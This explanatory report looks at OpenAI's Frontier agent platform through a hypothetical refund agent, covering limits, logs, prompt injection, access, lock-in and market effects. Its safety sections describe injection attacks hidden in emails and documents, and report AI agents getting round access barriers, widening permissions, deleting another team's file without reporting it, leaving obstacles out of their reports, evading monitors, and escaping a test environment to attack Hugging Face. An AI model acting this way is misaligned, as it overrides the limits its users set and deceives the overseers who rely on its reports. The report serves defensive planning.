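An agent can also ask for approval too often. If it handled 300 refund requests a day and needed approval each time it issued a refund, updated the CRM or emailed the customer, it would ask 900 times a day. A clerk answering that many approval requests will probably start approving them without reading them. It would make more sense to let the agent update the CRM freely and require approval only for payments.

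ChatGPT has a workspace-wide setting for when it asks for approval before using an application, but OpenAI notes that this setting covers ordinary conversations. For workspace agents, the builder decides when the agent asks. An administrator who has set ChatGPT to ask before every change therefore cannot assume that the company's agents will do the same.

### Limits in software and limits in words

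The firm could write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions or enter it as an action constraint, and the rule would work very differently in each case.

When a refund limit is written in the agent's instructions, the model reads it before choosing an action. A good model will nearly always comply, but if it misreads an amount, or a customer's email leads it to apply an exception, nothing else stops the payment. When the limit is set as an action constraint, ChatGPT turns the sentence into a rule, which the builder reviews before adding it to the agent. A check on the request can then reject a $450 refund that exceeds the limit, even if the model has approved it. The builder's review is important because a mistranslated rule will be enforced just as strictly.

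Even a small failure rate matters when an agent does a lot of work. If the firm receives 5,000 requests above the limit each year and the model follows its instructions 99.8% of the time, the firm will pay ten refunds it should not. Errors may be much more common when someone is trying to cause them. In prompt injection, for example, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent follow their instructions. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

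Different people can also control the two kinds of limit. Anyone with editing rights to a workspace agent can rewrite its instructions and publish the new version. Administrators control the limits that apply to the whole workspace, so a builder cannot remove them.

Instructions do not grant access either. According to OpenAI, a skill can explain how to summarize notes, but reading those notes from Google Drive still requires a connection and permission to open the file.

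Software limits work well for things a program can check exactly, such as an amount, a recipient or a file name. They are much less useful for deciding whether a photograph shows a cracked chair or whether an angry customer deserves an exception. The firm has to describe its policy in words and leave those judgments to the model, with the $200 limit capping the cost of each bad one.

OpenAI has also tried reviewing an agent's decision before the agent acts on it. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and "a separate check before dots act" for dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. For persistent agents that it runs itself, OpenAI combines automatic review with agent identities, monitoring and a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach). A model-based review can cover questions that a fixed rule cannot, but it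 can make mistakes, so it does not replace a hard limit on payments.

Enforced limits also depend on keeping passwords away from the model. An agent that can run code and knows the billing password could log in directly and skip the $200 check. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, said it is "essentially game over" if a credential enters the text a model is processing. In *OpenAI’s Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren’t designed for agents*, Fowler (2026) describes the alternative, in which a separate program receives the agent's request, attaches the credential and sends it only to an approved destination. Fowler was writing for 1Password, which sells credential management tools, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

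OpenAI calls Frontier's limits "guardrails", which could mean software checks, written instructions or both. A company considering Frontier should ask which limits would still hold if the model tried to break them.

### Access that changes with the task

OpenAI promises to limit an agent's access to "exactly what each task requires." This is an ambitious version of least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Taken literally, the promise means the refund agent could open one customer's records while working on her ticket and would lose that access when the ticket closes. The controls for workspace agents are coarser. A builder sets them for the whole agent, so an agent handling one customer's refund can usually read every other customer's invoices too.

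Narrowing an agent's access is difficult because agents change their plans as they work. Chantzis said that current systems lack the "continuous authorization" that agents require. In Fowler's example, a coding agent starts with files on a computer, decides it needs documentation from the web and downloads it, and no system checks again whether it should. A person approved the agent's access only once, at the start, before it was clear what the task would involve.

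The refund agent would have a similar problem if a delivery date were missing and the agent needed to look it up on the courier's website. The firm could give the agent web access for every ticket, or give it none and have a clerk handle tickets with missing dates. It would be better to grant access for that one search, but OpenAI has not shown that Frontier can do this.

### What the logs record

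Companies can export records of workspace agents' activity through OpenAI's Compliance API, which is available on its Enterprise and Edu plans. According to OpenAI, these records cover the creation, completion and failure of each run, the agent's messages, its requests to other applications, and every time it reads or changes a memory. Companies can also retrieve each agent's full configuration and a history of changes to it. Elastic, whose software collects and searches logs, provides a second source by documenting much the same categories for its own customers.

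These records would show the firm that the agent read an order, checked the delivery date and requested a $180 refund, but not whether the refund was right. They also arrive with a delay; OpenAI aims to make 99% of events available within 30 minutes. If a faulty agent paid a wrong $200 refund every minute, it could pay out $6,000 before anyone noticed it in the log. An administrator can then unpublish or delete the agent, but this does not recover the money.

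The logs also expire after 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, and a company then has only what it has downloaded. If a customer disputes a refund six weeks later, the relevant logs could easily be gone unless the company has archived them.

Even a complete log from OpenAI would cover only part of what happened. Fowler describes how an agent's work can appear under a person's name in one system, a service account in another and an API token in a third. Each entry looks valid, but nothing connects them. At the office-supplies firm, someone would have to match the support ticket, the agent's run and the entry in the billing software to find out why a customer received $180. Passing the same ticket number to all three systems would make this much easier, but the firm would have to arrange it before the dispute. OpenAI similarly recommends that companies decide how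 they will review, approve and reverse changes that agents make to data in other systems before giving those agents to many employees.

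## What can go wrong when an agent has access to company systems?

An agent that can pay refunds and read customer records can also pay the wrong person or send those records to a stranger. An outsider might trick it, or it might have more access than it needs. It might carry information from one job into another, or finish a task in a way nobody approved. Most of the public evidence on these failures comes from tests of OpenAI's models and related products, not Frontier itself.

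### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same input, and has to distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this by putting hostile instructions in that input. The user can type them (a direct attack), or the agent can encounter them in an email, webpage or document it reads while working (an indirect attack). Indirect attacks are the bigger worry for an AI coworker, because an agent like the refund agent starts work whenever a stranger writes to it.

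OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker put a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in office products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, mentions EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user clicking on anything. Fortune (2025) reported that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent in Atlas, a browser where OpenAI says employees can work with Frontier's agents.

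The more effective prompt injection attacks now look like ordinary scams. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI said filters usually miss such messages because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

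OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and in March 2026 it advised developers to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. It compared an agent to a support worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so its software caps how much the worker can refund. The refund agent's $200 limit restricts the damage in the same way.

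The Decoder argued that OpenAI's comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can train people to recognize a scam but only OpenAI can fix its model. That is a fair point about blame, but the advice is still good because a cap in the billing software works regardless of who is at fault for the attack.

### How often the attacks work

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model it built to find successful prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, about two in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, down from about 38. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the older model's figures describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

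Astra had also trained against GPT-Red, so an outside test is more informative. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra with its safeguards on, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting repeated attempts is realistic because an attacker can easily send another email. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for one of Anthropic's own models. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

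Cross reported that GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, a company that chooses Sol to save money would face nearly 14 times as many successful attacks as it would with Astra.

The test most like an AI coworker's daily work used dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept rewriting an email in response to the agent's actions, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

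These results are very good, but they do not rule out all risk. Emails within one run are not independent tests, and 100 clean runs could still occur with a true failure rate of up to about 3% of runs (at 95% confidence). Human testers also found weaknesses in how early versions of dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the rules on when dots must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It said the remaining known attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

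Willison (2026) describes another encouraging case, in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. That agent was instructed never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. A refund agent cannot be quite as strict, because its job is to act on customers' emails.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate systems when agents do long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but it sells AI security services and so benefits from showing that the problem persists.

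### What the defences cost

A defence should be tested on both how many harmful actions it stops and how much legitimate work it blocks, because an agent that refused every request would be safe but useless. OpenAI measured both for Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before they run, using 180 disallowed actions and 5,000 real requests from its employees' agents. The reviewing model did well on the disallowed actions overall, but somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action.

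The office-supplies firm would need both numbers for its own work. If a reviewer wrongly blocked 2% of 300 refunds a day, clerks would have six extra cases to handle, which is a small amount of work in return for stopping theft. The same error rate on 10,000 routine CRM updates would create 200 extra cases, and the firm would probably turn the reviewer off for those updates.

OpenAI also uses a check called Safe Url to see whether ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. If so, it blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. This helps even after an attack has fooled the model.

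Another defence is to give agents narrow tasks. OpenAI warns users against broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. But an AI coworker's ongoing job can be almost as broad. "Resolve refund requests" is safer than "look after customers", although the second sounds more like what a manager would tell a new employee.

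### More access than the job needs

An injected instruction can only make an agent do what its access allows. If the office-supplies firm connects the refund agent through an administrator's login, a successful attack could reach every supplier's bank details. With that login, the agent's own mistakes could also do much more harm.

Agents sometimes widen this access themselves. OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. In rare cases, Astra used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. It received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a summary of OpenAI's June 2026 findings by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials.

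A company can therefore start with narrow permissions and end up with broad ones. The obvious precaution is to block the agent's account from changing permissions, so that the refund agent cannot expand its own role by creating logins or editing access rights.

OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to be easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when the model should ask the user before acting. The table shows how often the models caused harmful outcomes.

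| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with payments. It made little difference to Astra overall and did not reduce its data leaks. This is probably because a payment is easy to recognize as needing approval, while attaching the wrong file may not look like a disclosure.

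OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. They do suggest that a company should not rely on the model to ask when it should. If the refund agent's account can email only the customer on the ticket, the agent cannot email her records to a stranger, whether or not it detects the danger.

### Information that travels between jobs

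Suppose an agent that files invoices reads a fake email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and saves the new account number to a memory that all the firm's agents share. No money is lost yet, because this agent cannot pay anyone. But the payments agent later finds the number in the shared memory, with no sign that it came from a stranger, and uses it for the next payment.

OpenAI's security engineers say an attack needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, the firm had sensibly given the risky reading to one agent and the risky action to another, but the shared memory reconnected the source and the sink.

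Private information can leak the same way. An agent helping the finance manager in the morning may learn that a customer is close to bankruptcy. If it drafts a sales email to one of that customer's competitors that afternoon, it should not use what it learned.

OpenAI tested this kind of boundary in dots. Each agent did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, so the agent had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for going beyond the task when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten.

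OpenAI found no severe breaches in these samples, only violations such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. Still, an AI coworker might handle hundreds of tasks in a row, and the trend is in the wrong direction. In a separate test where permissions changed partway through a task, dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit. Companies should therefore tell an agent when its limits change, and restart it for unrelated work when they can.

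Agents may also follow instructions that other agents have left for them. OpenAI tested models in a simulated browsing task with a message board that contained improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Sol in 11%. Astra posted or replied on the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions. A company's shared memory differs from this message board, but it also contains text that an agent did not write and may trust too readily.

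Shared context is useful because every agent can draw on the same information, but this also increases the damage a compromised agent can do. Suppose a firm has ten agents, each needing a different tenth of its records and each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If each agent can read only its own tenth, the expected share of records exposed is 1%. If every agent can read everything, one compromised agent can expose all the records, and the chance of that is nearly 10%.

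The firm can limit this risk and still keep much of the benefit. All ten agents can share the definition of "active customer", which is not secret, while only the payments agent can read bank details. Writing to shared memory needs stricter rules than reading it. A person could approve any new memory that other agents will use, and the payments agent could take account numbers only from the supplier database.

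### Is one platform safer than many?

A defender of Frontier could reply that the alternative is worse, because departments will use agents anyway. If each department buys or builds its own, nobody will know how many agents there are, what they can access or who is in charge of them. When the firm discovers the fake bank details, it will have to search every tool that might have copied them, whereas on one platform it might need to correct only a single entry.

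OpenAI's workspace agents are one example of how a company can oversee agents centrally. Companies can already export logs and change histories. In April 2026, OpenAI also promised administrators a console view of every agent in the organization and the data sources each one is connected to. A company with agents spread across a dozen products would struggle to compile such a list.

This is a strong argument for managing agents in one place, but a much weaker one for letting them all read the same data. A company can have one list of agents, one set of logs and one off switch while keeping the agents' access and memories separate. The benefit also depends on employees using the approved platform, because an agent that someone in sales connects to a personal account will not appear in Frontier's dashboard.

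### Finishing the task by unapproved means

Agents can also cause trouble when nobody has attacked them and their instructions are clear. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. A model that learns to keep trying may also learn to get around obstacles. For example, it could treat splitting a $450 refund to get under the limit as a way to solve the problem.

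In one test, OpenAI placed models in office tasks just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that would probably stop many of these attempts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

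The missing report makes the deletion worse, because the other team would learn about it only when their work failed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A supervisor who rates the refund agent should therefore check the billing software as well as the agent's summary.

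Models may also behave better in tests than in real use if they suspect they are being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, against 0.75% in the original employee traffic. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found more unauthorized attacks by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI used simulated cybersecurity exercises and turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result is weak evidence about office work, but it is evidence against the simple claim that each new model behaves better than the last.

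In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

This does not mean that a refund agent is likely to attack another company. The evaluation asked agents to exploit software, and many of the agents involved had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

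But METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Both points matter to companies that use agents, since few of them can monitor agents as closely as OpenAI can.

Impossible tasks are common in offices. A customer may ask for a refund on an order that does not exist, or a manager may want a report from data that nobody collected. The agent needs an acceptable way to stop, and the firm's evaluations should give it full marks for correctly reporting that it could not do a task. If only closed tickets score well, the firm encourages the agent to close them by any available means.

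OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehavior whenever outside customers use it with tools. But in tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

### Who answers for the mistake?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot had only given bad advice, not moved money or changed records.

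Whether the office-supplies firm could recover such a loss from OpenAI depends largely on their contract. OpenAI leaves incident response for workspace agents to the customer's administrators, but that is operational advice and does not determine who pays for the loss.

Responsibility for a loss is harder to assign with Frontier because OpenAI's own engineers may help build the agent. Suppose an OpenAI engineer enters the refund limit as $2,000 instead of $200, a company employee approves the set-up, and the agent then pays $1,900 in response to a fraudulent email. The engineer, the employee and the model would all have contributed to the loss. The company would want a contract that covers configuration errors as well as software faults, and a record of who set the limit and who approved it.

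## Can Frontier run other companies' agents and work with existing software?

The refund agent in the examples so far runs on OpenAI's models and tools. A company of any size would probably also have agents that came with its other software, and perhaps a few that its programmers built on another company's model. OpenAI says Frontier can manage all of them. The diagram on its current product page includes third-party agents, which neither OpenAI nor the customer made. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI executives also told reporters at the launch that Frontier would work with such agents.

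OpenAI did not name the other vendors. *OpenAI Frontier*, an analysis from the research firm Futurum (Ashley, Kirkpatrick, Montenegro and colleagues, 2026), reports that Frontier supports agents that use models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Neither the launch post nor the product page confirms this. If it is true, a company could use OpenAI's platform to manage an existing agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude.

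OpenAI also promised that customers would not have to replace their existing software. In the launch post, OpenAI said customers could connect their data and applications through "open standards", with "no new formats", and keep the agents they had already deployed.

Goldman reported that Fidji Simo called this approach a recognition that "we're not going to build everything ourselves". Simo said large companies would need many different partners, and that Frontier could help software makers sell to them. She also expected companies to adopt OpenAI's tools faster this way. That is probably right, because few companies would give up a working CRM to try a new platform. OpenAI has another reason to be open, which Simo did not mention. Customers would find it much harder to drop a platform that manages all their agents than one that runs only OpenAI's.

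### What "works with" can mean

Suppose the office-supplies firm rents a support agent from a vendor. The agent answers delivery questions on the firm's website, runs on the vendor's servers and uses a model from an OpenAI rival. Frontier could work with this agent in several ways, and OpenAI has documented some of them much better than others.

Frontier's business context layer is meant to connect a company's data, but OpenAI has not published a list of the products it supports. In April, Dresser named Databricks and Snowflake, whose platforms store and analyze companies' data, among the partners that help fit OpenAI's technology into customers' existing systems. She did not explain how either one connects to Frontier.

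OpenAI offers three ways to connect workspace agents to tools: ready-made apps, the Model Context Protocol standard, and custom integrations. Frontier supports the same protocol, and OpenAI's engineers build custom connections for customers who need them.

The public evidence that Frontier can register an outside agent is little more than the box in the diagram. To list the rented agent in its dashboard, Frontier would need at least a record of what the agent does, who is responsible for it and which accounts it uses. OpenAI has not published instructions for adding an agent or said whether the agent's vendor has to cooperate.

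**Sharing context.** OpenAI is more explicit here, writing in the launch post that software teams can "plug in and build agents that benefit from the same shared context". The rented agent could then look up the firm's 30-day refund rule instead of keeping its own, possibly outdated, copy. But this wording fits new agents vendors build for Frontier better than agents already running elsewhere. Sharing context also sends company information to the vendor's servers, so the firm would have to decide what the vendor may see. OpenAI mentions "the right controls" for this but doesn't describe them.

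Dresser described Frontier as a layer "governing all of a company's agents". OpenAI has not fully explained how this would work for an agent that runs on someone else's servers. Frontier could presumably cut off any data or tools that the agent reaches through Frontier. But if the agent also has its own login to the company's billing software, Frontier could not stop it from using that login.

Evaluation has a similar limit. The firm could send the rented agent 200 old delivery questions and compare its answers with the correct ones without knowing how the agent works. But if 20 answers were wrong, the firm would have to ask the vendor to fix the agent, because only the vendor can change its instructions.

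Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that companies might like Frontier because it could "catch and tame wild agents" from tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Cowork. Employees can start such agents on their own computers, which makes them the hardest kind to control from a central platform. A buyer could largely settle whether Frontier can control outside agents by asking OpenAI to connect one it did not build and then switch it off from Frontier's dashboard.

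### The one standard OpenAI has named

OpenAI used the phrase "open standards" twice in its launch post without naming any, and it does not name one on the current product page either. TechTarget reported that the only specific detail available was support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to connect language models to tools and data.

For the refund agent to use the billing software through MCP, the software's maker would write a small program called an MCP server. The server provides a list of tools, such as "find invoice" and "issue refund", and describes what each one does and what information it needs. The agent's harness, the program around the model, fetches this list and adds it to the model's input. When the model chooses "issue refund" and fills in an invoice number and an amount, the harness sends the request to the server. The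 server makes the refund in the billing software and returns the result.

A shared protocol saves work because each agent and application has to support it only once. A firm with 10 agents and 12 applications needs up to 120 connectors if it writes a separate one for every pair. With MCP, it needs 10 agents that can use the protocol and one server for each application, or 22 pieces of software. The saving is smaller in practice, since someone still has to decide what each agent may do in each application.

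OpenAI's support for MCP is good evidence that tools and data can connect to Frontier through an open protocol. If the billing software has an MCP server, the firm can use the same server with Claude or any other agent that supports the protocol.

But MCP does not define terms such as "active customer", so two servers can still return different numbers. It also has no format for moving an agent's memories or test scores between platforms.

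MCP helps only a little with third-party agents. A vendor can present a whole agent as a single tool, so the refund agent could send it a question and get an answer. Neither the refund agent nor Frontier would have access to the steps in between. Google created another protocol, Agent2Agent, for exchanges between agents, but OpenAI did not mention it in the launch post or on the product page. The claim "built on open standards" is therefore well supported for tools but mostly unsupported for agents.

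### The Frontier Partners

OpenAI also named six young AI companies as its first Frontier Partners. Abridge and Ambience make software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Harvey sells AI for legal work, Clay helps sales teams research potential customers, and Decagon and Sierra sell customer-service agents.

OpenAI says the partners will work with it to learn what customers need, and will design products and support their deployment. It wrote that they are "committing to go deep with Frontier", but described no finished product from any of them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* describes the six as services firms that would deploy Frontier, while OpenAI calls them "builders" and expects them to design products as well.

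The partnership could save these companies a lot of work. OpenAI says each connection to a customer's systems otherwise becomes a one-off project. Harvey, for example, might have to connect its product to different document stores and permissions at every new client. If those clients already used Frontier, Harvey could in principle connect to Frontier once and reach all of them.

The risk for partners is that OpenAI might later sell a similar product. In July, five months after naming Decagon and Sierra as partners, OpenAI introduced Presence, a product for customer-service agents. Simo's statement that OpenAI would not build everything was still true, but it gave those two companies little protection from competition with OpenAI.

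Databricks and Snowflake are in a similar position. Ashley and colleagues pointed out that both had spent years working on ways to give AI agents well-governed company data, which Frontier's business context layer is also meant to do. This overlap may help customers, who can keep their business definitions in Snowflake and still use them with OpenAI's Data agent.

### Could a company leave?

Lock-in means a customer stays with a supplier it would prefer to leave because switching costs too much. OpenAI has not published a way to export a customer's work from Frontier, so the answers below are mostly inferences from how each part works.

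| What the firm has built up | Can it move? | What it would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Data in its CRM and billing software | Yes, if the data stayed in those systems | Logins and connections |
| MCP servers | Yes | Permissions for the new agents |
| Agent code that uses the open-source Agents SDK | Mostly | Instructions and tools that depend on OpenAI's models or services |
| Test questions with correct answers | Yes, if it kept a copy | The scoring system |
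| Definitions in the semantic layer | Yes if they are in Snowflake or a similar product, otherwise unknown | Possibly all of them |
| Employees' ratings and past scores | Unknown | The record of which changes helped |
| Agents' memories | Unknown | Every correction since the agents started |

Memories would probably be the worst loss, because an agent moved without them would have to repeat searches it had already done. Exported memories might help a different agent less than the original one, since notes about which tool to use are useless if the new agent has different tools.

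This form of lock-in grows as the product gets better. OpenAI promises that agents improve with experience and that companies that adopt AI early will have a "compounding advantage". If so, a customer would lose more by leaving after three years than after three months, even if OpenAI does nothing to keep it.

A customer that stays with OpenAI can also lose its work, because OpenAI sometimes withdraws products, as it did with its agent canvas and Evals in November. A firm that kept its own copy of its test questions could keep using them elsewhere.

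AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes a related product that keeps the agent's memory, skills and identity inside Amazon's cloud. The customer would depend less on OpenAI's servers and more on Amazon's, but would still depend on OpenAI's models and the Codex harness.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would treat a rival's agent fairly. Ashley and colleagues thought Frontier's neutrality would attract companies that use several clouds, because Frontier does not belong to a single cloud or suite of applications. Constellation Research thought the large cloud providers "simply look more neutral". Constellation's view is more convincing on models, because OpenAI promised fast access to its own models on Frontier but not to anyone else's. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest if Frontier scored a Claude agent against one of OpenAI's own, particularly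 if an OpenAI model did the grading.

A company that avoids Frontier can still be locked in to another supplier. Constellation Research suggested that some companies might choose Frontier to avoid depending on an existing software supplier. If the office-supplies firm built all its agents inside its CRM vendor's product, it would have the same trouble with memories and evaluations, and the vendor would also hold its customer records. With either product, the firm should keep its definitions, test cases and tool connections in a form it controls and, before signing, get a right to export memories and ratings written into the contract.

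### The fall in software shares

Frontier launched while shares of software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent out software over the internet, were crashing. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% on Tuesday, February 3, and another 0.73% on Wednesday. By then, companies in the index had lost about $830 billion in market value since January 28, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*.

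On Thursday, February 5, the day OpenAI launched Frontier, the index fell another 4.6%. Singh and Ahmed, writing for Reuters, put the total loss at about $1 trillion after seven days of decline. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and other internal work, fell 7.6% that day. Microsoft fell 5%, and Salesforce, which sells CRM software, fell 4.7%. Struta (2026) reported for S&P Global that a broader index of North American software companies was down more than 20% for the year by February 6, while the S&P 500 was flat.

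Reporters gave several causes for the fall in software stocks. Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) blamed a new legal tool from Anthropic, one of several plugins that adapt its Claude Cowork agent to particular professions. Fortune (2026) linked a loss of $300 billion in a single session to an earnings call at the data-analysis company Palantir, where executives argued that AI had become good enough at writing and managing business software to make many suppliers irrelevant. Palantir's executives had an interest in making that argument, since their company also sells software to large companies. Struta named new coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

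The slide began eight days before Frontier launched, so Frontier cannot have started it, though it may have added to Thursday's losses. Goldman wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's new agent products had together "spooked investors", but her article appeared half an hour before American markets opened that day, so it described investors' mood before Thursday's trading. OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex that Thursday, and share prices alone cannot show which announcement investors were reacting to.

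Investors worried that companies would use AI to write their own software and stop renting it. They also worried that companies would keep the software but let agents use it, so that fewer employees needed access. Frontier is much more relevant to the second worry, because its agents depend on the CRM and billing systems that a company already has.

### Fewer users, fewer licenses

Many software companies charge for each user, or "seat". Goldman said agents threaten this model because a customer may see no reason to pay for salespeople's seats if an agent can carry out a sales process without anyone logging into Salesforce. Lian Jye Su, another Omdia analyst, made a similar point in Cyber Daily about Claude Cowork, which investors saw as a threat because Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow rely on people continuing to use their products.

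The software's screens also matter less if employees can give instructions elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that AI coworkers should be useful through any interface, "not trapped behind a single UI or application". A salesperson who asks ChatGPT for a customer's order history does not see the CRM vendor's menus or its advertisements for its own agents. Goldman reported that investors feared OpenAI and Anthropic would come between software companies and their customers and take the sales of new AI products. Fortune described OpenAI's alliances with consulting firms as a further danger to software companies, which also depend on such firms to install their products.

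An invented case shows how much money is involved. A customer pays for 1,000 CRM licenses at $150 a month, or $150,000 a month in total. Agents take over part of the work, and the customer cuts the number of users by 30%:

**700 licenses × $150 = $105,000 a month**

The vendor loses $45,000 a month, or $540,000 a year. It could require a license for the agent too, but one agent account can do the work of many people, so this would recover only $150 a month at the normal price. To make up the loss, it could raise the price of the remaining licenses by 43%, to about $214, but the customer would surely resist.

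The vendor could also charge for what the agents do. Suppose the 300 people who no longer use the CRM each handled 500 cases a month. The agents now handle those 150,000 cases, and the vendor would need to charge:

**$45,000 ÷ 150,000 cases = $0.30 per case**

A fee of thirty cents per case seems easy to collect, especially since the vendor controls the connection that agents use to reach its data, but the income is less predictable. If the agents handled only 100,000 cases one month, the fee would bring in $30,000 and leave the vendor $15,000 short. If agents made it so cheap to follow up with customers that the number of cases doubled, the vendor would earn more than before.

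With the usage fee, the customer's CRM bill is back to $150,000 a month, and the customer also has to pay OpenAI. The customer benefits only if the wages the agents save, or the extra work they do, are worth more than OpenAI's charges. To drop the CRM altogether, it would need somewhere else to keep its customer records and the permissions and rules that protect them, and OpenAI does not claim that Frontier provides this.

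### The replies

Simo insisted that Frontier was meant to embrace software companies. This was a fair description of the product in February, because Frontier needed their systems in order to be useful. But it doesn't address the argument about seats, since a CRM company could keep every customer and still lose 30% of its licenses.

Salesforce first responded with its own agent platform, Agentforce. According to Goldman, Salesforce and Microsoft, which has similar Copilot agents, are betting that customers will prefer agents inside the systems that hold their data to a general agent that works across all their systems. Madhav Thattai, a Salesforce executive, calls Agentforce an "operating system for humans and agents", according to TechInformed. Frontier and Agentforce therefore compete to do the same job, although each company also wants its product to work with the other's.

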